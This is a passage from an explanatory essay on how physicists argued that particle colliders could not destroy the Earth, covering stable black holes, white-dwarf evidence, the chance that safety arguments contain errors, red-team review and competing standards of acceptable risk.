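With eight or more dimensions, the black hole would weigh only about 100,000 tonnes after 100 billion years and would be absorbing mass at a rate equivalent to 300 kilowatts. In seven dimensions, the equivalent power would reach about 10 gigawatts after billions of years, compared with the 40,000 gigawatts of heat that already flow out of the Earth. Neither black hole would threaten the Earth in the roughly five billion years the Sun has left.

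Warping of the extra dimensions can shorten the distance at which gravity returns to normal, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine how fast a black hole would grow. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), the black hole would take longer to destroy the Earth than the Sun will last. If the distance is greater, the black hole could destroy the Earth much sooner, and the safety argument needs other evidence.

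### White dwarfs and neutron stars

A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star, often with about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. Cosmic rays hit white dwarfs as they hit the Earth. To use white dwarfs as a natural precedent, Giddings and Mangano had to show that cosmic rays would make enough black holes there, that the star would stop them, and that the black holes would then consume the star well within its known age.

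Whether the star can stop a black hole depends on its column density, the mass per square centimetre along the black hole's path. The column density is about 10¹⁰ grams per square centimetre through the centre of the Earth and 13 × 10¹⁵ through a white dwarf with the mass of the Sun, over a million times more. They calculated that stopping a 14 TeV black hole would take at most 0.7 × 10¹⁵ grams per square centimetre in five dimensions, 6.5 × 10¹⁵ in six and 20.2 × 10¹⁵ in seven.

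In seven dimensions, therefore, the star has to be heavier than the Sun. One with 1.1 times the Sun's mass provides 21 × 10¹⁵ grams, a margin of only 4 per cent, which is smaller than the uncertainty of about 10 per cent in the column densities. The argument doesn't depend on this margin, because the heaviest seven-dimensional black holes grow too slowly to threaten the Earth, and those below 6 TeV, which grow fastest, need less than 2 × 10¹⁵ grams to stop them.

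Cosmic rays would produce the fewest black holes if all the high-energy ones were iron nuclei, because an iron nucleus divides its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, leaving each with much less. Even in this worst case, a white dwarf would accumulate more than 5,000 black holes in 10 million years. The argument only works for weakly magnetic white dwarfs, because a strong magnetic field would drain energy from the cosmic rays before they reached the surface. The paper lists eight suitable stars, with ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years.

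For the last step, the two physicists reversed their earlier assumptions and calculated the slowest growth instead of the fastest. A black hole in the late stages of growth would still consume a white dwarf roughly 19,000 times faster than it would consume the Earth. If a white dwarf has survived such black holes for 100 million years, the Earth should survive them for about two trillion years.

This argument also avoids the problem of observer selection, because people could have existed even if there were no old white dwarfs. It applies if gravity returns to normal at a distance above about 1.5 nanometres. The slow-growth argument covers distances below 20 nanometres, so the two overlap, and a moderate error in either boundary would not open a gap.

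Neutron stars are at least ten million times denser than white dwarfs and would stop a black hole almost immediately. But their magnetic fields are so strong that few cosmic rays reach them with enough energy to make black holes. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked at neutron stars that orbit an ordinary star. Cosmic rays would make black holes in the companion, and neutral ones would fly into the neutron star unaffected by its field. A billion years in such a system is equivalent to about two million years of full exposure. If 10 per cent of the cosmic rays were protons, the neutron star in a typical system would have received about ten 14 TeV black holes in the eight-dimensional case, enough to destroy it, but it might have received none if nearly all the cosmic rays were heavy nuclei. Giddings and Mangano thought that high-energy neutrinos would provide many more, but nobody had yet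 detected neutrinos of the necessary energy.

The neutron-star argument is therefore weaker, but with eight or more dimensions it is only a backup. For the LHC to harm the Earth within the Sun's lifetime, extra dimensions would have to exist and have the right size, Hawking would have to be wrong that black holes evaporate, and black holes would still have to lose their charge. Astronomers or physicists would also have to be badly mistaken about white dwarfs. Giddings and Mangano gave no probability but concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

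### What the 2008 review added

The 2003 review by Blaizot and colleagues relied mainly on evaporation to dismiss black holes. The 2008 review by Ellis and colleagues mainly added the difference in speed, the evidence from dense stars, and new RHIC data on strangelets. It took its calculations on stable neutral black holes from a paper by Giddings and Mangano, and Mangano was an author of both documents. On this point the review therefore summarized the paper rather than checking it, though CERN's Scientific Policy Committee later examined both.

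Magnetic monopoles that might make protons decay should be far too heavy for the LHC to produce. Blaizot and colleagues nevertheless calculated that a light one would destroy only about a microgram of matter before leaving the Earth. Ellis and colleagues added that the Earth would easily stop any monopoles made by cosmic rays, because their magnetic charge makes them interact strongly. The difference in speed therefore doesn't matter for monopoles, and the Earth's survival is directly relevant to their safety.

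*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) criticises the physicists for abandoning one safety argument after another as theory changed. In 1999 they considered collider black holes impossible. Once theories of extra dimensions made black holes conceivable, they argued that the black holes would evaporate, and later they cited white dwarfs as evidence of safety. The article also reports that John Ellis told *Physics World* in 2010 that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion".

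CERN's early confidence was stronger than its early arguments justified, because its conclusion stayed the same while the reasons for it changed. Each new argument dealt with a real weakness in the last one, and the changes don't show that the LHC was dangerous. But the fix came late. Peskin (2008), in *The end of the world at the Large Hadron Collider?*, notes that CERN injected the first beams on 8 August, ten days before a journal published Giddings and Mangano's paper. If the white dwarf argument had failed, CERN would have found out after building the machine.

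### Plaga's metastable black holes

That same August, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga described a black hole that could devastate the Earth without destroying a white dwarf. Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that evaporate at once or never. Plaga (2008), in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, used a model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which a small black hole hardly radiates but becomes brighter as it grows.

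In his example, a black hole trapped in the Earth reaches about one kilogram within a few milliseconds. By then it emits 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, equivalent to 12 megatons of TNT every second. The radiation pressure holds back surrounding matter, so the black hole absorbs only as much mass as it radiates and stops growing. It would consume about 17,000 tonnes of the Earth a year and release heat at 1,300 times the planet's natural rate. If it stopped near the surface, it would look like a huge nuclear explosion next to the collider.

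Inside a white dwarf, the same black hole would go unnoticed. It would emit less than a millionth of the Sun's power, about 10,000 times less than the star already loses as it cools, and the star would survive for more than ten billion times its present age. The survival of old white dwarfs would therefore not be evidence against this scenario. A natural precedent is evidence of safety only if the feared event would also do visible damage in the natural setting.

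Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied within weeks that Plaga had calculated the power incorrectly. The standard formula for Hawking radiation depends on the black hole's radius *R*:

power ≈ (*D* − 3)⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × *ħc*²/*R*²,

where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *c* is the speed of light. For Plaga's radius of 10⁻⁵ centimetres, they obtained about 0.1 microwatts, which is 10²³ times less than he had claimed. With five dimensions the formula gives closer to one microwatt, but the difference is irrelevant here.

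They traced the error to a formula that calculates the radiated power from the black hole's mass, using the relationship between mass and radius in ordinary four-dimensional gravity. Under that relationship, a black hole of between one kilogram and 100 tonnes would have a radius of 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻²⁰ centimetres, not 10⁻⁵. As a result, Plaga's calculation gave radiation far stronger than Hawking predicted, even though he had assumed it would be weaker.

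In a revised version of his paper, Plaga maintained that the disagreement came from different starting assumptions about black holes, not from a technical mistake. He argued that nobody knows how a black hole behaves as it outgrows the extra dimension, which is true but doesn't explain why the radiation should increase so much. Casadio and Harms, whose model he had used, also argued against catastrophic growth in a 2009 calculation with a colleague.

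Plaga's other objection is harder to dismiss. Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes with masses at least three times the Planck energy, because the usual theory becomes unreliable below that. Plaga pointed out that a collider might still make lighter ones. If these interacted more weakly than expected, they might escape from white dwarfs as well.

The short reply did not address this. The original paper gives a partial answer. A black hole must capture matter to grow in the Earth, and capturing matter should also slow it down in a star. Neutron stars would also stop objects that interact much more weakly than those white dwarfs can stop. Still, the calculations don't cover these lighter black holes, and the case against them depends more on theory.

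*Do microscopic stable black holes contribute to dark matter?* (2010) describes another possibility, in which Hawking radiation works normally until a black hole shrinks to a minimum mass, then stops and leaves a stable remnant. Black holes could then be stable even if Hawking was right, contrary to an assumption in the simpler version of the safety argument.

### What the LHC has found

Plaga cites an early prediction that the LHC might make up to one black hole per second. The LHC has found none. An evaporating black hole should produce a burst of many energetic particles. In 2018 the CMS experiment, one of the LHC's two main detectors, ruled out such black holes with masses up to about 10 TeV in some models with extra dimensions.

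That search would have missed a stable neutral black hole, which would leave the detector unseen. Searches for collisions in which energy seems to disappear, as it would if gravity carried some of it into extra dimensions, are more useful for safety. By 2021, the ATLAS experiment had used these searches to show that the Planck energy is above roughly 11 TeV in six dimensions and 6 TeV in ten, if the extra dimensions are not warped. A black hole three times as heavy as the Planck energy would then weigh at least 18 TeV, more than the LHC can produce. This argument does not cover warped theories or Plaga's lighter black holes.

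These results came from running the LHC, so they could not have been part of a safety argument for it, but they can be part of one for the next collider.

### The Future Circular Collider

CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider would first collide electrons and positrons at energies far below the LHC's. The safety question concerns its planned second stage, which would collide protons at about 100 TeV. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) set out to repeat the LHC analysis for a collider of this energy. They recalculated how many black holes the Earth would trap and considered several new ways for nature to produce them. In their abstract, they claim to exclude stable charged black holes but not neutral ones.

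Some of the old arguments extend easily. The Sun can stop charged black holes well above 100 TeV. With seven or more dimensions, black holes would grow even more slowly than before, because one near 100 TeV could exist with a higher Planck energy, and therefore weaker short-range gravity. In seven dimensions with a Planck energy of 33 TeV, Giddings and Mangano's formula gives a growth time of about two trillion years.

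With six dimensions, the white dwarf argument is no longer enough. Giddings and Mangano calculated stopping only up to 14 TeV. If their worst-case formula still holds at higher masses, a white dwarf with 1.2 times the Sun's mass could stop six-dimensional black holes only up to about 24 TeV. But the ATLAS limit implies that, without warping, any that their method covers would weigh at least 33 TeV. In that case, growth in the Earth would take at least seven million years, which is far longer than a human lifetime but much shorter than the Sun's remaining life. For five dimensions, the white dwarf limit is about 53 TeV, also well below the new collider's energy.

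Neutron stars could fill this gap if enough cosmic rays are protons. A proton needs about 5 × 10¹⁸ eV to match the collision energy of a 100 TeV collider, and many cosmic rays exceed that. An iron nucleus needs 56 times as much, or about 3 × 10²⁰ eV, which is at or beyond the highest energies ever recorded. In 2008 the evidence seemed to favour protons, but later measurements at the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina suggest that heavier nuclei become more common at the highest energies. This hardly mattered for the LHC, because even cosmic rays made entirely of iron would have produced enough black holes in white dwarfs, but the natural precedent for a 100 TeV collider could depend on the proportion of protons. CERN does not expect to run the proton collider before the 2070s, so physicists have several decades to determine that proportion.

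## Allowing for errors in the safety argument itself

The physicists' limits on collider risks go as low as 2 × 10⁻³⁶, but nobody can be nearly that sure that a calculation contains no mistake. In *Probing the Improbable*, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg of Oxford point out that a calculated probability holds only if the calculation and everything it relies on are sound. If a mistake is much more likely than the calculated disaster, most of the risk may come from the possibility of a mistake.

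### The error formula

Let *X* stand for the disaster and *A* for the argument being sound. The rules of probability then give

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*),

where the vertical bar means "given".

- P(*X*|*A*) is the number in the safety report, the chance of disaster if the argument is sound.
- P(*A*) is the chance that the argument is sound, which is usually close to 1.
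- P(*X*|not *A*) is the chance of disaster if the argument is unsound.
- P(not *A*) is the chance that the argument is unsound.

The error term is the chance that a safety report is flawed multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is. Suppose the reported risk is one in a billion, the report has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The error term is then one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk.

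*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that CERN's chief science officer told *The New Yorker* in 2007 that CERN officials had instructions to call the probability of an LHC disaster zero, not very small. At most, zero is the value of P(*X*|*A*), the probability of a disaster if the physicists have made no mistake, so calling a disaster impossible doesn't remove the error term.

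Nuclear safety engineers were already using the same formula. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, consider software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. If it passes 4,603 tests without a failure, engineers can be 99 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies. But that assumes the tests resemble real emergencies. If the engineers are only 99 per cent sure of this and cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is false, their total doubt rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. Ten times as many tests would reduce the statistical doubt to about 10⁻²⁰, but the 1 per cent doubt about the assumption would remain.

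### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg divide argument errors into failures of theory, model and calculation. An astronomer predicting whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, starts with a theory of gravity, builds a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the asteroid and the planets, and then calculates the asteroid's path. The theory and model only need to be accurate enough to answer the question.

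Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is an example of a failed theory. He calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, at least a hundred times too young, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the rock. A Los Alamos model failed in 1954, when a bomb exploded with a yield of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had left out a reaction of one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a failed calculation, in which one program used imperial units and another used metric.

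An argument is sound only if all three parts hold, so

P(*A*) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

The collider reviews had problems of each kind. Relying on Hawking radiation risked an error of theory, and using iron as a substitute for gold risked an error of model. The RHIC panel apparently made an error of calculation by leaving a factor out of its gold-only limit on vacuum decay.

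### How often scientific arguments are wrong

There are no good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so *Probing the Improbable* borrows figures from other fields:

- Cokol and colleagues found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. They estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
- García-Berthou and Alcaraz found flaws in about 11 per cent of the statistical results they sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying.
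- Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time when giving drugs, even though lives depend on it.
- Audits have found errors in about 88 per cent of spreadsheets in everyday use.

Ord and his colleagues suggest, based on the hospital figures, that a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation is not unreasonable. Longer arguments have more places for mistakes. The supernova argument by Dar and colleagues needs about 30 steps. If each step has only a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument is 0.3 per cent, over a million times the annual risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ that the argument was meant to establish.

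"Probing the Improbable" says it would be very bold to put the chance of a serious flaw in the LHC safety argument much below 10⁻³, though it grants 10⁻⁴ for the sake of argument. These numbers are educated guesses. The error rates it cites come from biomedical papers and drug charts, which are not much like theoretical physics, and most of the mistakes in those samples probably didn't change a conclusion.

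The safety reviews are a more relevant sample, though a tiny one. The RHIC panel misread its own safety margin in 1999, and RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the observer-selection flaw in the case against vacuum decay. Serious flaws in these arguments therefore seem much more common than one in 1,000. But neither correction changed the verdict, so flaws that overturn a verdict must be rarer, though there are too few reviews to estimate how much rarer.

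The definition of "sound" therefore matters. If it means free of any mistake, P(not *A*) might be above 10 per cent, but P(*X*|not *A*) would be very small because most mistakes are harmless. If it means free of any mistake that invalidates the limit, P(not *A*) is lower and P(*X*|not *A*) is higher. Either definition works, but a reviewer who combines P(not *A*) from the first with P(*X*|not *A*) from the second will exaggerate the risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* uses the general error rates to suggest a one in 10 or one in 100 chance that the LHC assessment is wrong, and says this chance mostly determines the ceiling on the risk. That is correct for a ceiling, but it amounts to assuming that any error would mean disaster.

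### Two experiments with the same stated bound

Suppose two laboratories each submit a report that estimates the chance of destroying the Earth at 10⁻²⁰, and each report has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw that invalidates that estimate.

One laboratory wants to drop a steel ball down a mine shaft, and somebody fears the impact will start an unknown reaction in the rock. Meteorites hit the Earth and the Moon far harder, and nobody has proposed a mechanism for such a reaction. A reviewer might put the chance of disaster at 10⁻¹⁵ even if the calculation were wrong.

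In this invented case, physicists have discovered that small black holes are stable and that some will stay inside the Earth. The other laboratory wants to run a collider after this discovery, and its safety argument relies entirely on a calculation that the black holes grow too slowly to matter. If that calculation were wrong, the reviewer would have little other reason to expect safety, and might put the chance of disaster in that case at one in 100.

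| | Steel ball | Collider |
|---|---|---|
| Stated bound | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Chance that the argument is flawed | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Chance of disaster if it is flawed | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻² |
| Error term | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Total risk | About 10⁻¹⁸ | About 10⁻⁵ |

The stated bound contributes almost nothing to either total. If both laboratories lowered their bounds to 10⁻⁴⁰, the total for the steel ball would fall by about 1 per cent and the total for the collider would hardly change. Someone who read only the stated bounds would treat the two experiments alike, although the collider's total is ten trillion times higher.

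### Whether a failed proof is evidence of danger

As Busza and colleagues told their critics, a flaw in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger, and the formula allows for this. If an argument turns out to be worthless, the reviewer must rely on the remaining evidence, so P(*X*|not *A*) is roughly the probability of disaster estimated from that evidence alone. This can be very low for a disaster that requires several unlikely conditions.

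Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg thought it overly bold to put P(*X*|not *A*), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is unsound, below 0.15 per cent for the LHC without a substantive argument. They were considering a failure of the safety report as a whole. That limit seems too pessimistic if only the white dwarf calculation has failed, because the report also argues that a dangerous black hole would need extra dimensions of the right size and would have to avoid evaporating.

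At a 2008 conference in Oxford, Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the white dwarf argument, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* explains in a footnote that this was the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the laws of physics allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes. To calculate the risk of disaster, a reviewer also needs a starting probability that the laws of physics allow the LHC to make such black holes.

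Suppose that starting probability is one in a million. If the calculation is certainly right, the white dwarf's survival reduces it to below 10⁻⁴⁶. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong and the star would have survived anyway, its survival reduces the probability only to about 10⁻⁹. That is still good evidence, since it makes the danger a thousand times less likely. The further reduction by a factor of 10³⁷ depends on assuming that the physicists made no mistake.

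Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. *Probing the Improbable* answers that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This works for pencils, but the reviewer must still judge when a mechanism is plausible enough to count.

The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that Ord and his colleagues are wrong and reviewers should take a reported risk of one in a billion at face value, and a 10 per cent chance that the corrected figure of one in a million is right. The average risk is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported risk.

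### How much a second argument helps

Physicists also point out that the collider reviews don't depend on a single argument. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But arguments that share an assumption can fail together. The table shows the chance that both fail when part of each argument's one in 1,000 chance of failing comes from a shared assumption.

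| Share of the doubt that both arguments have in common | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One tenth | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Half | About 1 in 2,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

Suppose two safety arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and a tenth of that chance comes from an assumption they share. Adding the second argument then cuts the chance of failure only about 10-fold, to roughly one in 10,000, instead of the 1,000-fold cut it would give if the two were independent. A third argument with the same assumption would hardly help, because the chance of failure can't fall below one in 10,000 until someone checks that assumption.

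*Probing the Improbable* praises Giddings and Mangano for giving three arguments in sequence, based on evaporation, electric charge and dense stars. If each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. The arguments are probably more independent than most, because the white dwarf argument starts from the assumption that the other two are wrong.

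The strangelet arguments overlap more, because many of them rely on the same theory of quark matter. In *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, Calogero (2001) doubted that reviewers could multiply the probabilities of the separate conditions, and said it was a fallacy to multiply probabilities based on theory by those based on observation. Kent agreed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the two kinds of probability are not independent, since the limits from the Moon and stars also use theory.

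Several reviews can all miss the same mistake, as happened during the LHC's construction. One of its magnet units exploded during a test in 2007 because of a design mistake. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the magnets, said that four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed "some very simple balance of forces". If each review had an independent one in ten chance of missing the mistake, all four would miss it only once in 10,000 cases. It is more likely that the reviewers made the same assumptions.

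Safety engineers have tried to account for independence in their methods. Bloomfield and Littlewood define two arguments as independent if each gives 90 per cent confidence in a claim and together they give 99 per cent, but they think this is unlikely in practice. They add that designing the second argument to avoid the first's known weaknesses might make the pair stronger than two independent arguments. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) adds up the support from independent sources but averages the support from dependent ones, so two dependent sources that give equal confidence give no more together than either does alone.

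Shared assumptions are easy to overlook because engineers usually draw a safety argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence below. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2026) point out in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* that a tree does not show when one factor undermines several branches.

### What a reviewer can do

Kent recommended giving the work to two teams, one to make the case for safety and the other to find flaws in it. He credited the idea to Calogero, who wanted a blue team to assess the experiment objectively and a red team to genuinely try to prove it dangerous. The teams would then debate each other's conclusions. Calogero thought all the RHIC studies up to then had been blue-team work.

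Kent acted as a one-man red team for RHIC, and the panel revised its report after he criticised it. But Kent understood that the US government had already authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first report, and he knew of no attempt to have them reauthorised. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version. A red team therefore needs to finish before anyone approves the experiment.

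Independent recalculation is the best protection against simple errors, provided the second team works from the original data. For years, Kent's paper gave the RHIC panel's weakest 1999 limit as one in 5,000 instead of one in 10,000. Johnson repeated the doubled figure in 2009, probably because he had relied on Kent. He later questioned it, and Kent corrected it in 2015.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg think replication and opposing teams could in many cases reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. This seems optimistic for errors in a theory or model. A thousandfold reduction would require the checkers to catch 999 of every 1,000 flaws, and people with the same training are likely to miss the same ones. A laboratory could test its checkers by planting known errors in a report, though real flaws may be harder to find.

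A reviewer should also ask which assumption would weaken the bound most if it were wrong. Kent argued that a bound is only as good as the confidence people can have in every hypothesis behind it. He wrote that even a one in a million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when the Earth is at stake. Dar and colleagues, for example, could have shown how their bound changes with the speed at which strangelets break up, so that readers could judge the assumption for themselves.

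It also helps to have a weaker claim that would hold if the main one failed. Strigini (2025), in slides for a meeting of dependability researchers, calls such claims "backup claims". Suppose engineers claim a risk of 10⁻⁷, with a 10⁻³ chance that they are wrong, but can still defend a limit of 10⁻⁴ if they are. The possibility of error then adds at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ to the risk, for a total of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. Without the backup claim, they could only guarantee a total of at most about 10⁻³.

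Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found that this kind of accounting is demanding for AI. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. They examined part of a safety case claiming that an AI model could not significantly help with cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but 95 per cent confidence in the whole required 99.3 per cent confidence in each. By the same arithmetic, a total doubt of one in a million would require a doubt of about one in seven million for each component. They recommend red teams from outside the company. They also propose using language models instead of human experts to estimate the probabilities, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce but would not make the models' errors independent.

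Some assumptions can be tested before the dangerous experiment. *Probing the Improbable* suggests checking whether a risk model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. Kent thought further theoretical work, perhaps with a cautious series of preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have improved the RHIC limits greatly before the collider ran at full energy.

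## Setting an acceptable risk and choosing who decides

Physicists can calculate an upper limit on the risk of a disaster, but they can't use physics to decide how low that limit must be for an experiment to go ahead. When Kent wrote *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, it seemed to him that nobody had ever seriously examined that question, even though Los Alamos and Brookhaven had both gone ahead with their experiments.

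### Counting expected deaths

Kent multiplied each limit on the risk by the roughly six billion people then alive, all of whom would die in a catastrophe. By the supernova argument, the risk from RHIC was at most 2 × 10⁻⁸, which gives 120 expected deaths. The RHIC panel's weakest limit from the Moon, one in 100,000, gives 60,000, and its strongest, 2 × 10⁻¹¹, gives about 0.12.

Most people ignore a personal risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸, about an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. Kent argued that a laboratory can't ignore it on behalf of everyone. If RHIC had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, for example through a radiation leak, no government would have authorised it. He guessed that most people would set the limit below ten deaths. A small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number, because people will accept a sure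 small loss to avoid a possible huge one, as they do when they buy insurance.

Alvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists behind the supernova argument, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. He was right that the result, 120, is an upper bound, not a prediction. If current theory is right, the true number is zero. Kent agreed, but replied that anyone who relies on a limit alone should ask whether they would go ahead if they knew the risk was exactly that high. If they wouldn't, they need more evidence.

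Kent's test is fair, and it refutes both groups' original claim that their limits were reassuring by themselves. It doesn't affect the panel's separate theoretical case that RHIC was safe.

### Stricter and looser standards

Kent then looked at the risks that governments already refuse to accept. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board had rules for sites that store solid nuclear waste. The risk of serious harm to the people most exposed always had to be below one in 100,000 a year, and operators had to keep reducing it until it was below one in a million. Kent extended this to the whole world:

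1. An accident at such a site would typically kill fewer than ten people, so he took five as a typical number.
2. The world's population was about a billion times larger than that.
3. A disaster that kills a billion times as many people should be at least a billion times less likely, so the limit becomes 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁹ = 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

Counting future generations makes the standard much stricter. If ten billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, each for about a century, then destroying the planet would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times the number of people alive, which lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year. Kent cited the board's rule that future people deserve at least as much protection as present ones. But that rule covers people who will exist, and doesn't settle whether it is a loss if people never come to exist. Kent accepted that this was controversial.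 He suggested asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone; anyone who says yes already gives future lives great weight.

Officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test". An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and might well wipe out humanity. Under the test, an experiment is acceptable if it adds less risk than asteroids do, or less than about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent thought this irrational, because one danger doesn't justify adding another. A company that killed 10,000 people a year could hardly defend itself by saying that far more people die of natural causes. People may also be able to deflect asteroids, so that risk isn't necessarily unavoidable.

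One objection to Kent's own standards is that they ignore the benefits of research. He granted that a collider might lead to a discovery that saved many lives, and that the chance of this could be larger than 10⁻¹⁵. But he noted that benefits can only justify a risk, not make it negligible, and the public had heard that the risk was negligible.

His standards are also very hard to meet once a reviewer allows for the possibility that a safety argument is wrong. If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it is flawed has to be below 10⁻¹² for the total to stay below 10⁻¹⁵. Only an experiment that looks extremely safe even without the argument could pass.

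### Putting a price on the Earth

Richard Posner, an American federal judge, compared RHIC's costs and benefits in dollars in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Johnson sets out the calculation:

- The research is worth $250 million a year, or $2.1 billion over ten years after discounting later benefits. Posner admitted that he had plucked this number out of the air, and thought it far too generous.
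- Building and running the collider costs $1.7 billion.
- Human extinction costs $600 trillion. This comes from valuing each of six billion lives at $50,000 and doubling the total to allow for future people. Discounting reduces it to $500 trillion.
- The chance of disaster is one in 10 million a year, or one in a million over ten years, which makes the expected loss $500 million.

The result is a net loss of $100 million, so Posner suggested that RHIC might not be worth running.

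Johnson showed how easily the answer changes. When he valued the research at $350 million a year and each life at $35,000, he got a gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future people, but including it still leaves a gain of about $950 million. The probability matters just as much. If Posner had used the supernova limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸, the expected loss would have been only $10 million and RHIC would have had a net gain of $390 million.

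The price of a life is the most doubtful input. Studies of the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs put it at about $5 million. Posner used a hundredth of that because he thought people demand disproportionately little to accept very small risks. Johnson objected that a death is equally bad however unlikely it was beforehand. This seems right, and Kent's argument from insurance would raise the price. At $5 million a life, the expected loss is $30 billion even without counting future people. At the other extreme, American common law awards no damages for death itself, so the damages for an instant end of the world would be zero.

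Posner's method at least shows how much risk a given set of values would allow. With his prices, RHIC breaks even at a risk of 8 × 10⁻⁷ over ten years, or 8 × 10⁻⁸ a year. The table compares this with the other standards.

| Standard | Highest acceptable risk per year | Supernova limit (2 × 10⁻⁹ a year) | Weakest Moon limit (10⁻⁶ a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even at Posner's prices | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | Passes | About 12 times too high |
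| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ | Twice too high | 1,000 times too high |
| One expected death in ten years | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 120 times too high | 60,000 times too high |
| British radiation policy | 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 million times too high | A billion times too high |
| The same, counting future lives | 10⁻²² | 20 trillion times too high | 10,000 trillion times too high |

The loosest standard allows nearly a thousand trillion times as much risk as the strictest. The choice of standard hardly matters for vacuum decay, because the calculated limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ meets every standard if the argument behind it is sound. For strangelets, the choice determines whether the evidence from the Moon and stars is enough.

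### Declining to name a number

The RHIC panel's revised report did not set an acceptable level of risk: "We do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit". That was reasonable for four physicists, who had no special authority to decide what risks the public should bear, but it left the decision to the people running the project. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that American regulators often act against private companies over a one in a million chance of killing a single person. The Department of Energy, which owns RHIC, faced no such rule when it judged its own experiment.

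CERN went further and avoided probabilities altogether. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* describes a talk that John Ellis, a co-author of the 2008 safety review, gave to colleagues that August. An audience member remarked that Ellis had "very wisely" not used the word "probability", and Ellis agreed. Martin Rees, co-author of the 1983 paper on whether an accelerator could trigger vacuum decay, had earlier put the LHC's risk at no more than one in 50 million. Ellis said he had since obtained a statement in which Rees denied ever making an estimate and said he didn't believe there was any risk.

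CERN's chief science officer, Jos Engelen, explained this policy by saying that quantum mechanics gives almost everything some tiny probability, including a pen falling through a table, and that the public would misunderstand a physicist who said so. Johnson calls this a straw man, since the critics weren't worried about random quantum events. They had proposed that the LHC might make black holes and that these might not evaporate. A reviewer can ignore random quantum events and still say how confident physicists are that black holes would evaporate.

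The wording, which had no numbers attached, also became stronger from one document to the next. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The 2008 review, which relied on their paper, said that black holes presented "no conceivable danger", and the CERN Scientific Policy Committee called the result a "much stronger safety proof".

### Who reviewed the colliders

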